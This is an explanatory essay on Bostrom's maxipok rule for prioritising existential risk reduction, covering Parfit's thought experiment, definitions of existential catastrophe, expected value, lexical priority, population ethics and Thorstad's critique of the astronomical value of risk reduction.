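# Maxipok: how much priority should reducing existential risk have?

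## Existential catastrophe, expected value and lexical priority

Maxipok is a rule of thumb for people who want to act for the good of humanity as a whole. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated it in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) as maximizing the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Moral philosophers debate how much the long-term future should count against the needs of people alive now, and maxipok is near one end of that debate because, taken literally, it puts existential safety ahead of every other good.

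Bostrom builds on a thought experiment that the philosopher Derek Parfit set out on the last pages of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compares three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the people in the world.
3. A nuclear war that kills all of them.

Hardly anyone disputes the order, but Parfit asks which of the two steps down is larger. He thought the step from near-extinction to extinction was much larger than the step from peace to near-extinction, and he expected most people to disagree. Measured by deaths, the first step is 99 times larger, since in a world of eight billion people the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills 80 million more. But extinction also rules out any human future. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization is only a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history were compressed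 into a day, everything so far would take up less than a second. The descendants of the first war's 80 million survivors could live through the rest of that day, but the second war would leave no one to do so.

This argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that the survivors have a decent chance of rebuilding, since if they never recover, most of what extinction would destroy is lost anyway. The second is that the history extinction prevents would be worth having. Parfit claimed support for the second from two groups who otherwise agree on little. Classical utilitarians would see a loss in the vast sum of happiness that never comes about. Others see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. They would see a loss in missing the highest achievements of those kinds, which probably lie in future centuries. The judgment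 therefore doesn't require adding up happiness, but it does require treating something that never comes to exist as a loss. People who hold a person-affecting view, on which what matters is how people fare who exist or will exist anyway, may well count only the deaths.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess about popular opinion in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They asked members of the public to compare a version of the three outcomes in which the second killed 80% of people instead of 99%. Among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23% of British and 19% of American respondents thought the second step was larger. The shares rose to 50% and 39% when the question included a short text about the long future that survivors could still have, and to 77% and 67% when respondents were told that this future would be very long and far better. Much of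 the disagreement with Parfit therefore seems to come from what people attend to and what sort of future they expect. But even after reading about the long future that survivors could have, half of the British respondents and a majority of the Americans still gave the answer that he rejected.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Parfit wrote about extinction, but Bostrom's concept of existential catastrophe is wider. It covers the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and anything that permanently and drastically destroys that life's potential for desirable development. An existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life in general, not the biological species, so descendants who had changed themselves beyond recognition could still be part of humanity's future.

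His classification turns on technological maturity, by which he means capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest level that is feasible at all. He distinguishes four classes of existential catastrophe:

- *Human extinction.* Humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity. Someone might, for instance, release an engineered virus that spreads for a long time before it shows itself and then kills everyone.
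- *Permanent stagnation.* Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. A nuclear war might bring down industrial civilization, and the survivors might never rebuild it.
- *Flawed realization.* Humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a way that wastes most of the value it could have achieved and that nobody can later put right. Bostrom's example is a world in which machines have replaced biological minds and have no conscious experience. Such a world could be immensely rich, with no one in it to enjoy the riches.
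- *Subsequent ruination.* Humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects and then loses them for good, perhaps in an encounter with a hostile intelligence from elsewhere.

Humanity can therefore survive and still suffer an existential catastrophe. In one variety of permanent stagnation, which Bostrom calls plateauing, progress levels off far below technological maturity, though perhaps somewhat above where we are now. People might live a little better than we do, generation after generation, but this would still be an existential catastrophe because of everything humanity had permanently given up.

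The definition also excludes some horrors that one might expect it to include, because it depends on whether the damage is permanent, not on how much suffering there is. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002), which first defined the term, gave as examples of "endurable" disasters a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years. Humanity could recover from either. Parfit's first war, which spares 1% of people, would also be excluded if the survivors rebuilt, but included if they never did.

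Existential catastrophe is a partly evaluative concept. We could in principle find out whether humanity had gone extinct or stopped developing without settling any question of ethics. But to call a technologically mature civilization dismally flawed, we need a view about what it could have been and how far it fell short. Bostrom accepts this, and adds that an existential catastrophe doesn't have to be bad by definition. A particular extinction might be fairly benign on some theories of value, and one existential catastrophe might even do good by preventing a worse one.

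### Expected value and probability

Nobody gets to choose between Parfit's outcomes directly. A treaty or a research programme makes some outcomes more likely and others less so, and we need a way to compare actions whose results are uncertain. The standard tool is expected value: take each possible outcome of an action, multiply its value by the probability that the action leads to it, and add up the results. In symbols, with the sum running over all possible outcomes *o* of an action *A*,

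EV(*A*) = Σ P(*o* given *A*) × V(*o*).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with an umbrella. The chance of rain is 60%. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it at home is worth 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. Taking it therefore has an expected value of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Suppose the outcomes stay in the same order, but carrying the umbrella is worth 4, a dry walk without it 8, and getting wet 2. Leaving it at home then has an expected value of 4.4 and taking it 4, so leaving it becomes the better choice. We have to know how much better one outcome is than another, not just which is better. This is why Parfit's question about the size of the two steps matters in practice.

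Suppose a government can pay for one of two programmes (the numbers are invented). The first lowers the chance of a war that kills 99% of people from 20% to 10%. The second lowers the chance of a war that kills everyone from 2% to 1%. If only people now alive count, the first programme saves 792 million lives in expectation and the second 80 million, so the first is about ten times as good. But suppose that extinction would also prevent a trillion future lives, that survivors of the smaller war would recover and go on to have those descendants, and that each future life counts as much as a present one. The second programme is then worth about ten billion lives and the first still 792 million. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so the ranking reverses only because we now count extinction as a much larger loss.

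Most people do not set their priorities like this. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that the median American participant put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to reach 30% before prevention should be society's highest priority. When participants in another of their surveys ranked eight public issues, extinction risk came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. A short training course in expected-value reasoning did not raise its rank. These findings are only weak evidence that the public is making a mistake. The expected value of an effort depends on how much it would reduce the risk, and the likelihood of a disaster tells us little about that. Some participants may also reject the idea that the lives of people not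 yet born should count so heavily.

Humanity has never gone extinct, so we cannot estimate the probabilities in these sums from the frequency of past cases. Bostrom takes probability to be roughly the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would have given the evidence now available. In this sense, a cave is unsafe to enter if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it, even if it is empty. His historical example is the first test of an atomic bomb, which some people at the time worried might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still classes the test as an existential risk because the people who had to decide did not know it.

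A reasonable degree of belief also has to allow for errors in the experts' own calculations, which can account for most of the probability when the estimated risk is very small. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that the analysis is seriously flawed, in which case the chance of disaster is one in a hundred. The possibility of a flaw then contributes one chance in a hundred thousand, which is ten thousand times the original estimate.

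The formula above uses the probability of an outcome *given an action*, so an action reduces existential risk only if catastrophe is less likely given that action than given the alternative, with both judged on the same present evidence. This means that even if risk is a matter of belief, we can't reduce it just by coming to feel safer.

It also matters whether people report a reduction in percent or in percentage points. In the example of the two wars, each programme halves a risk, but the first reduces it by ten percentage points and the second by only one, and we multiply the stakes by the reduction in percentage points. Coleman and colleagues report that the median answer in a survey of 80 specialists was a 6% chance of extinction this century. A cut of one percentage point would lower that to 5%, while a cut of one *percent* would lower it only to 5.94%, a reduction less than a sixteenth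 as large. Bostrom uses percentage points, often tiny fractions of one. A millionth of a percentage point is one chance in a hundred million.

### Lexical priority

So far, safety and other goods trade against each other at some rate, however steep. But one good has lexical priority over another when no amount of the second makes up for any loss of the first. Alphabetical order works the same way, since later letters matter only when the earlier ones are tied. "Azure" comes before "baby" no matter which letters follow the "b". In *A Theory of Justice* (1999), the political philosopher John Rawls gave equal basic liberties this kind of priority over the principle that governs economic inequality.

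Rawls was wary of lexical priority. He thought it seemed to offend our sense of moderation and could at best approximate the truth. He also saw that it works only if the top principle makes demands we can fully meet, since otherwise the lower ones never come into play. A society can perhaps secure equal liberty and then move on to the economy, but Bostrom himself says we can't reduce existential risk to zero, because some physical catastrophe that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago might reach us at any moment. If existential safety had strict lexical priority, every other good would matter only when two actions left the probability of catastrophe exactly equal.

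A very large finite weight on safety can resemble lexical priority, but the two differ over gambles with a small chance of catastrophe. Suppose someone in a safe but poor future is offered a gamble that will probably make it rich but carries some chance of catastrophe. If safety has lexical priority, they must refuse however small that chance is, because any loss of safety outranks any gain in wealth. If safety has a huge but finite weight, some chance is small enough to accept. For example, if catastrophe is worth 0, safe and poor 1,000,000, and safe and rich 1,000,001, the gamble breaks even when the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000,001. Ordinary expected utility theory requires that such a point exist, an assumption known as continuity. A lexical ranking violates this assumption, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains.

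A weaker kind of superiority lies between the two. In *Value Superiority*, Arrhenius (2015) calls one good strongly superior to another if any amount of it is better than any amount of the other, and weakly superior if only some amounts of it are better than any amount of the other. For example, someone could think that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth more than any amount of ordinary benefits, but that cutting it by a billionth of a point is not.

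To assess Maxipok, we need to know which of these structures, if any, the priority of existential safety has, and in particular whether a tiny gain in safety may outweigh any present good, however large. Suppose a fund can either wipe out a disease that kills half a million people a year or lower the probability of existential catastrophe by one in a billion. If safety has lexical priority, we already know enough to choose the reduction in risk. If it has a finite weight, we need to know how large the weight is and whether to trust expected value when the probabilities are this small. Trusting it may commit us to fanaticism, the view that some prize is large enough to justify a gamble at any odds.

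## What the rule says and what it leaves open

Bostrom introduced maxipok at the end of his 2002 paper, after policy recommendations that ranged from tracking asteroids to delaying dangerous technologies. He thought that the combined probability of existential disasters was very substantial and the harm enormous, so reducing the risk should be a dominant consideration for anyone acting out of concern for humankind as a whole. He also worried that people drift towards "feel-good projects", and that work on existential risk offers less of that feeling because the risks don't yet cause anyone to suffer. He hoped the rule would help people set better priorities.

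A year later, in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom made a stronger claim to a narrower audience. He argued that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who want the largest possible sum of well-being and judge gambles by their expected value. Critics of maxipok still quote the line, as in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). Bostrom didn't remind these utilitarians that there are other moral ends, and hardly needed to, since they have no others. He gave a more qualified answer to utilitarians with a person-affecting view.

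In 2013 Bostrom repeated his 2002 rule almost word for word but changed the text around it. He had offered it as a rule of thumb for "moral action" and now limited it to *impersonal* moral action. He placed it directly after an estimate of how many lives the future could hold, so the argument relied more on the size of the loss than on the present level of risk. He also revised the definition of existential catastrophe, which determines what counts as an "OK" outcome. In 2002 a disaster short of extinction qualified if it permanently and drastically curtailed humanity's potential, whereas in 2013 it had to destroy humanity's potential for *desirable* development. Such a revision can change which actions the rule favours even if the rule's wording stays the same.

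### Whom it addresses and what it maximizes

Maxipok is for people acting from impersonal concern, with no special weight for themselves, their families or their country. A parent choosing a school isn't usually acting that way, and the rule doesn't imply that she should. It applies most clearly to a foundation that wants to do as much good as it can with its money. Bostrom writes of efficient philanthropy and argues that unrestricted altruism is too scarce to waste. He leaves open how much of a life or a budget should go to impersonal ends.

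Someone who follows maxipok maximizes the probability of an OK outcome, not expected value. Suppose one plan gives a 95% chance of a mediocre but OK future, and another gives a 94% chance of an OK future that is twice as good. If catastrophe is worth 0 and the mediocre future 1, the plans have expected values of 0.95 and 1.88, but maxipok favours the first. Maxipok and maximizing expected value always agree only under special conditions, for instance if our choices affect whether a catastrophe happens but not the average value of OK outcomes or of catastrophes. Expected value then rises and falls with the probability of an OK outcome. This is one way to understand Bostrom's claim, near the end of the 2013 paper, that "given certain assumptions" making the right decision simplifies to following maxipok.

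The rule also doesn't distinguish among catastrophes. Taken literally, it gives no reason to prefer painless extinction to a future of endless torment, because neither outcome is OK. Bostrom mentions in a note that on some theories of value a state can be much worse than nonexistence, but he sets the possibility aside.

The probability concerns the whole future, not just the next few years. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. It could burn less fuel and hover for longer, but it would eventually crash. Burning fuel faster may let it escape the Earth's gravity and travel through space for a very long time. Similarly, a follower of maxipok could accept more danger this decade in return for a better chance overall.

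Bostrom writes that maxipok is "at best" "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion", because there clearly are moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe. He doesn't list these ends or say how much they weigh, so we can't use maxipok to decide what to do when reducing existential risk conflicts with, say, keeping a promise.

His reason for caution is also narrower than the phrase "rule of thumb" suggests. It allows for conflicts between the good of humanity and something else, but it doesn't explain how the rule could mislead someone who cares *only* about the good of humanity, as it could in the choice between the mediocre plan and the better one. Critics and defenders disagree even about how to state this problem. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against a more precise version of maxipok that can be true or false, while a commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post summarizing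 the paper, replies that a heuristic can only be more or less useful.

### Satisficing and maximin

In 2002 Bostrom called maxipok "a kind of satisficing rule", a phrase he dropped in 2013. To satisfice is to look for something good enough instead of the best. He didn't explain the label, but it fits the way the rule treats outcomes, since any future that avoids catastrophe is good enough and a magnificent one counts no more. But the rule also maximizes the chance of an OK outcome, which isn't satisficing. Someone who has raised that chance from 90% to 99% still has the same reason to raise it to 99.1%. A woman selling her house would follow a similar rule if she did everything she could to make it likely that she got her asking price, but didn't care how far above it the final offer was.

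The name invites confusion with *maximin*, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. Suppose we can spend tomorrow either working on existential safety or at a party. Existential risk is never quite zero, so the worst case includes imminent extinction whichever we choose. The worst cases differ only in how we spend our last hours, and the party is more fun. As Bostrom points out, maximin therefore implies that we should all start partying as if there were no tomorrow. It would imply this even if the work would cut the chance of extinction from 50% to 1%, because maximin takes no account of probabilities. Maxipok favours the work if it reduces the risk at all. (Rawls also used "maximin" for a principle about the prospects of the worst-off classes in a society, and Bostrom notes that his objection doesn't necessarily apply to that.)

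### What counts as humanity's potential

To apply maxipok, we need to know which outcomes are OK, and this depends on how we define existential catastrophe. The philosopher Hilary Greaves compares several definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). The simplest covers only the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth. It leaves out a permanent world tyranny under which most people lead wretched lives, and a collapse after which the survivors never rebuild an advanced civilization. Greaves therefore looks for a definition that covers anything about as bad as premature extinction.

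On one definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it *in fact* causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Suppose you help someone across the road, which slightly changes who meets whom and which children are born, and a century later one of those children founds a permanent tyranny. Your help then seems to count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange" but not clearly a problem. You couldn't have foreseen the tyranny, and not helping might just as easily have led to one.

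The definition she prefers uses expected value. Let EV be the expected value of the future as things stand, EV(*C*) its expected value if event *C* happens, and EV(*X*) its expected value if humanity goes extinct at once and painlessly. Then *C* is an existential catastrophe if

EV − EV(*C*) > α × (EV − EV(*X*)),

where α is some large fraction below 1. The bracket on the right is everything that immediate extinction would cost us, and *C* has to cost more than the fraction α of it.

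"If *C* happens" could refer to what *C* would cause or to everything we would infer from learning of it. Greaves imagines a tyranny that has secretly become impossible to overthrow. If its subjects discovered this, they would expect far less of the future. But the discovery didn't cause the tyranny, so it seems wrong to call the discovery a catastrophe. She therefore suggests that EV(*C*) should reflect only what *C* would cause.

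Bostrom's definition refers to the destruction of potential, and it isn't obvious what potential is. If it were the value of the best future that remains possible, hardly anything would destroy it. Greaves gives the example of a world dictatorship that has a 1% chance of being overthrown. A wonderful future is still possible, but she thinks the takeover should count as an existential catastrophe. Potential could instead mean how well things would go if humanity acted as well as possible from now on, but this would exclude many of the cases that worry people. A permanent tyranny is frightening because we don't expect humanity to act well under it. Greaves concludes that potential is best understood as expected value, which makes a definition like Bostrom's equivalent to her own.

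The choice of definition can make a large difference to what maxipok recommends. Suppose a resistance movement could raise the chance of overthrowing the dictatorship from 1% to 20%. If we define catastrophe by expected value, the catastrophe happened at the takeover. Greaves suggests that we could call a later overthrow an "existential eucatastrophe", an event about as good as an existential catastrophe is bad, but history would still contain a catastrophe. Read literally, maxipok would then give no one a reason to join the resistance, because nothing could make the outcome OK. If we define catastrophe by what is actually lost, joining could help raise the probability of an OK outcome by up to 19 percentage points, which seems much more sensible. Bostrom's condition that the damage be permanent also gives the sensible answer, since a tyranny that people overthrow wasn't permanent.

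But the condition of permanence has a problem of its own. In another of Greaves's cases, a powerful sadist creates an enormous number of people this century and tortures them for their whole lives. They outnumber the people expected to live after 2200, by which time the sadist is dead and everything has returned to normal. The damage to humanity's prospects isn't permanent, so this would be an OK outcome. Greaves thinks that a condition of permanence may still be useful, because it focuses attention on realistic dangers and her case isn't realistic. This is a reasonable defence of the concept as a research tool, but the case still shows that an "OK" outcome can include horror on an enormous scale.

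### How much loss is drastic

Even if we agree on how to measure potential, we need to know how much of it must be lost for a disaster to count as existential, and Bostrom never gives a number. In 2002 he described survivable existential disasters as ones in which humanity ends up with an "extremely narrow band" of what is possible and desirable, or achieves what we value only to a "minuscule degree". In 2013 he wrote of realizing "but a small part" of the value that humanity could have achieved, which sounds less demanding. Three percent of the attainable value might not be minuscule, but it is surely a small part. He counts humanity's story as a success if it realizes a "reasonably large part" of its potential before the physical limits of the universe bring it to an end. A future with 30% of the attainable value isn't clearly an existential disaster or a success.

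Bostrom considered such a borderline case from the start, in an appendix to the 2002 paper. He imagines beings he calls hobbyists, who spend some of their resources on things like play and compete with others who spend everything on productive work. If property rights hold up well enough, the hobbyists survive but own an ever smaller share of the universe. He says that whether this is an existential disaster depends on how much potential is lost.

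Greaves accepts that her fraction α is "somewhat vague or arbitrary", and says one might set it at 90% but 50% would also be reasonable. The commenter on *Against Maxipok* uses roughly the 90% figure, counting a future as a catastrophe if it is less than 10% as good as it could have been. Greaves thinks the vagueness is desirable because the concept is vague in the same way. That seems right for a definition, since we can talk usefully about tall people without agreeing on a height. But it is more awkward for a rule of maximizing the probability of ending up on one side of the line.

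To see why, set extinction at 0 and the best attainable future at 100, and count a future as a catastrophe if it loses more than 90% of the attainable value. Two (invented) projects are competing for the same money:

- *Project A* makes a future worth 11 more likely by one percentage point, at the expense of a future worth 9.
- *Project B* makes a future worth 90 more likely by ten percentage points, at the expense of a future worth 11.

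Project A adds 0.02 to expected value and Project B adds 7.9, almost 400 times as much. But maxipok favours Project A, because the future worth 9 is a catastrophe and the future worth 11 is not, while Project B only replaces one OK future with another. If we lower the required loss from 90% to 50%, the futures worth 9 and 11 are both catastrophes, so Project A no longer reduces existential risk, while Project B reduces it by ten percentage points. Maxipok now favours Project B, although we have only changed what we mean by "drastic" and learned nothing new about either project.

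Bostrom partly answers this in a later remark, quoted in *Beyond Existential Risk*. He says the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones, and less useful if they vary continuously in value. If hardly any likely future is worth between 5 and 80, it makes little difference whether we set the threshold at 10 or at 50. The threshold is therefore harmless only if very few likely futures fall in the middle, which is a substantial claim about the future. Bostrom also argues in the 2013 paper that over so long a future even persistent inefficiencies add up to a very large loss, and that a temporary dip in welfare might be well worth it to make the long-term future slightly more efficient. But Maxipok gives no weight to such an improvement unless it takes us across the threshold.

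### The moral judgments inside the rule

The concept of existential catastrophe is partly evaluative, so although almost everyone wants to avoid catastrophe, people with very different values could share maxipok only if they also agreed on what counts as a flawed realization or a subsequent ruination. Bostrom compares the concept of existential risk to that of democracy. We need political philosophy to decide whether some real institutions are democracies, but not to see that a jar of sterile pebbles isn't one. Likewise, nearly everyone would agree that humanity had failed if a small population lived in misery in a wrecked ecosystem and never used its great technological powers.

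People would disagree about other futures. Bostrom suggests that a technologically mature civilization that never helped wild animals in distress could count as a flawed realization, if helping them is an important value. Someone who thinks we should leave nature alone might call the same civilization a success. He also says that permanently ruling out any radical transformation of human biology may be an existential catastrophe, while some opponents of human enhancement would see the transformation as the disaster. So two people who agree on all the facts could both follow maxipok while one works for the outcome the other is trying to prevent.

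The judgment even affects whether a disaster counts as already under way. In a note to the 2002 paper, Bostrom considers the view that a far more advanced future would be desirable in large part because many people now alive would be in it. On this view, he says, the roughly 150,000 deaths each day are part of an ongoing and potentially existential disaster. Those who don't share the view can regard these deaths as terrible without thinking that they threaten humanity's potential.

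Bostrom responds to such disagreements by treating uncertainty about values much like uncertainty about facts. Suppose a reliable genie offers to give humanity any future it wishes for, and everyone agrees on one. We would know exactly what was going to happen, but he thinks we would still face a serious existential risk, because the future we had chosen might be dismally flawed. The probability of an OK outcome therefore depends partly on how likely we are to be right about ethics, and better moral understanding could raise it just as better asteroid defences could. But to estimate that probability, we would have to decide how much credence to give rival moral views and how to act when they conflict. Bostrom is sure that we should take moral uncertainty into account, but he says that exactly how to do so is an open question.

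## The argument from the size of the future

People who agree about which outcomes are OK still need a reason to give the probability of reaching one so much weight. Bostrom's reason is the number of lives that an existential catastrophe would prevent. We can set out his argument as six premises:

1. Good lives have positive value, and their values add up.
2. It doesn't matter when people live, so a good life ten thousand years from now counts as much as a similar life today.
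3. Creating a good life has value, and not only saving or improving one.
4. The future may contain an astronomical number of good lives.
5. We can change the probability of existential catastrophe.
6. We should rank our options by expected value.

If all these premises are true, even a tiny reduction in existential risk may be worth more than anything else we could do with the same money, because we multiply it by so many lives. Much of the recent dispute is about how many lives we can expect and how much we can affect the risk. The other premises are ethical, except the one that ranks options by expected value. Critics object to that one mainly because of how it handles very small probabilities.

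### Bostrom's numbers

In 2013 Bostrom began with a scenario he considered conservative, in which a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Reducing existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is therefore worth a hundred million lives, which is also the figure Bostrom gives.

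Bostrom also used a much larger estimate of 10⁵² lives, which assumes that future minds run mainly on computers. If this estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, and there are no future lives otherwise, the expected number of future lives is 10⁵⁰. Reducing existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, should then be worth 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives. But Bostrom writes that it is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, which is only 10²⁰. The multiplication gives ten billion times more than he claimed.

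The discrepancy would ruin a calculation in most fields, but it doesn't change the recommendation here, because even 10²⁰ lives is more than ten billion times the world's population. Critics therefore achieve little by removing a few zeros from the estimate. They need to show that we shouldn't count most of these lives, or that we have no good reason to expect them.

### Which lives count

If creating good lives has no value, reducing existential risk is worth far less. On a person-affecting view, a catastrophe that killed everyone tomorrow would be bad for the roughly eight billion people alive, but not for the 10¹⁶ people who would never exist. Reducing the risk of that catastrophe by 10⁻⁸ is then worth 80 lives instead of a hundred million, however long civilization could have lasted.

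Existential safety might still be a good use of money on such a view, depending on the price. The philosopher Christian Tarsney compares some estimates in the notes to *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023). One, by Benjamin Todd, is that $100 billion would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If the catastrophe would otherwise come while present people are alive, that saves 80 million of them in expectation, at $1,250 each. This is cheaper than the roughly $3,000 per life that the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated for vitamin A supplements in 2021. But Tarsney's own, deliberately cautious estimate is that $1 million buys a reduction of only 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, which would make the price of saving a present life about $6 billion. Unlike someone who counts 10⁵⁰ future lives, someone who counts only present people can't ignore the gap between these estimates.

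Other views in population ethics also change the stakes. Those who care about average welfare have no reason to want more lives of the same quality. Many people think that creating happy people adds no value but that creating miserable ones is bad, in which case future lives can only count against survival. On critical-level views, a new life adds value only if its welfare is above some positive threshold. Suppose future lives have an average welfare of 10. If the threshold is 9, each life adds an average of 1 instead of 10, which is still an enormous total if there are 10¹⁶ of them. If the threshold is 11, each life subtracts an average of 1, so a small disagreement about the threshold can turn humanity's survival from an enormous gain into an enormous loss.

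Reducing extinction risk could also be good or bad on views that simply add up welfare, because future people might have bad lives. Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 60% chance of 10¹⁶ lives worth +1 each and a 40% chance of 10¹⁶ lives worth −1 each. The expected total is 0.2 × 10¹⁶, so reducing extinction risk by 10⁻⁸ is worth 20 million good lives instead of 100 million. If the bad lives are worth −2 each, the expected total is −0.2 × 10¹⁶, and the same reduction does harm. Bostrom's concept of existential catastrophe partly avoids this problem, since it presumably also covers a future full of misery. But then preventing extinction reduces existential risk by less, because in this example 40% of the additional chance of survival leads to a different existential catastrophe.

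The philosopher William MacAskill, a leading defender of longtermism (roughly, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future), is optimistic about the future because people sometimes benefit others as an end but rarely harm others as an end. In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) accept this claim about motives but reply that harming is easier than benefiting. They argue that accidental effects are therefore more likely to be bad than good, and that people who pursue their own or their families' interests tend to harm outsiders. This seems a good reason to discount optimism that relies only on people's motives. It doesn't show that most future lives would be bad, since people can do each other a great deal of harm and still have lives they are glad to live.

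One could also object that the timing of a life does matter. If we count welfare 1% less for each year that passes, a life a thousand years from now counts for about one 23,000th of a life today. Even an endless future with a steady population would be worth only about a hundred years of the present. Many philosophers doubt that the date of a benefit matters in itself. A less controversial reason to discount later lives is that humanity may not survive long enough for anyone to live them.

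### If the risk never falls

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad uses this reason to challenge the whole argument. He accepts for the sake of argument that we should add up welfare and maximize its expected value. He is responding to people who think both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Thorstad argues that a higher risk often makes prevention less valuable, though the opposite seems natural.

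He starts with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Every century of human existence is worth *v*, every century carries the same risk *r* of catastrophe, and every catastrophe is an extinction. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is then (1 − *r*)^*i*, and the expected value of the future is

*V* = *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as much as one century. If the risk is 0.1%, the future is worth 999 times as much.

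Suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, without affecting later risks. The chance of getting through the century rises by *fr*. If humanity gets through, the expected value of this century and everything after it is *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which does not depend on *r*. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% raises the value of the future from 4*v* to 4.5*v*, and halving it from 2% to 1% raises it from 49*v* to 49.5*v*. When the risk is higher, we remove more of it, but the future we save is expected to be shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain us only one century's worth of value.

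If we measure reductions in percentage points, pessimism about the risk lowers their value. A reduction of one percentage point is worth 0.05*v* when the risk is 20% and 0.5*v* when it is 2%.

Bostrom's conservative scenario has a billion lives per century. At a constant risk of 20% per century, humanity can expect five billion lives if it gets through this century, including this century's. A reduction of 10⁻⁸ is then worth 50 lives instead of a hundred million. The reduction should be multiplied by the number of lives humanity would have on average if it survived the danger we are trying to remove, but Bostrom multiplied it by the number humanity *could* have.

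Thorstad considers whether more optimistic assumptions would restore the astronomical value of reducing risk. Later centuries might be better than this one, with more people and higher welfare. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth 0.1*v* if all centuries are equally good. It is worth 0.5*v* if the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, 4.5*v* if it grows with the square of that number, and 60.5*v* if it grows with the cube, as it might if settlers spread through space in every direction. These gains are still modest compared with Bostrom's figures. If the risk is only 0.02% per century, the same proportional cut is worth 5 million *v* with quadratic growth and 75 billion *v* with cubic growth. Growth can therefore make a huge difference, but mainly if the risk is low.

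We might instead reduce the risk in every future century, perhaps by founding very durable institutions. But if the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by 10% in every century is worth only five-ninths of *v*, and even a 90% cut is worth only 45*v*.

### The time of perils

Someone who thinks the present risk is high can reply that it won't stay high. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. According to the hypothesis, new technology has given us the means to destroy ourselves before we have learned to manage it, but if we get through the next few centuries, the risk will fall to a low level and stay there.

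To model this, suppose that the risk is *r* for *N* centuries and a much lower *s* in every century after that. A safe future is worth *V*safe = *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *V*safe.

The first term is the gain during the perilous centuries, which is at most *fv*. The second term is the gain from reaching safety. We raise the chance of surviving this century by *fr*, but humanity must still survive the other *N* − 1 perilous centuries to receive *V*safe.

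The table gives the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk, in multiples of *v*, when the risk during the perilous period is 20% per century.

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Reducing existential risk therefore has astronomical value only if the perilous period is short and the later risk is extremely low. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend a great deal on getting through the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would be better off enjoying the time they have.

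The risk might fall in this way if humanity becomes wiser, as Sagan and Ord hope. Ord thinks of humanity as a young agent that could acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that some countries already have at least 5% of the world's population, so a government of all humanity would consider the interests of at most twenty times as many people as theirs do. He thinks this could make existential safety at most twenty times as important to that government, which isn't nearly enough. Thorstad may be underestimating the benefit of unity, because part of the danger comes from rivalry between states, and a united humanity would have no rival to race against. But much more would be needed to bring the risk down to one in ten thousand per century.

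Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic argument that Thorstad considers among the best. As people get richer, further consumption adds less to their welfare, and they also have more to lose. In Aschenbrenner's model, a society that allocates its resources optimally responds by moving labour and research from consumption to safety. Existential risk may rise at first, but under a range of assumptions it then falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that consumption drives the risk in this model, whereas most people who think the risk is high worry about technology, such as engineered pathogens. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a device that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it. And real societies don't allocate resources optimally. Every country would prefer the others to pay for safety, and voters and politicians often neglect the distant future.

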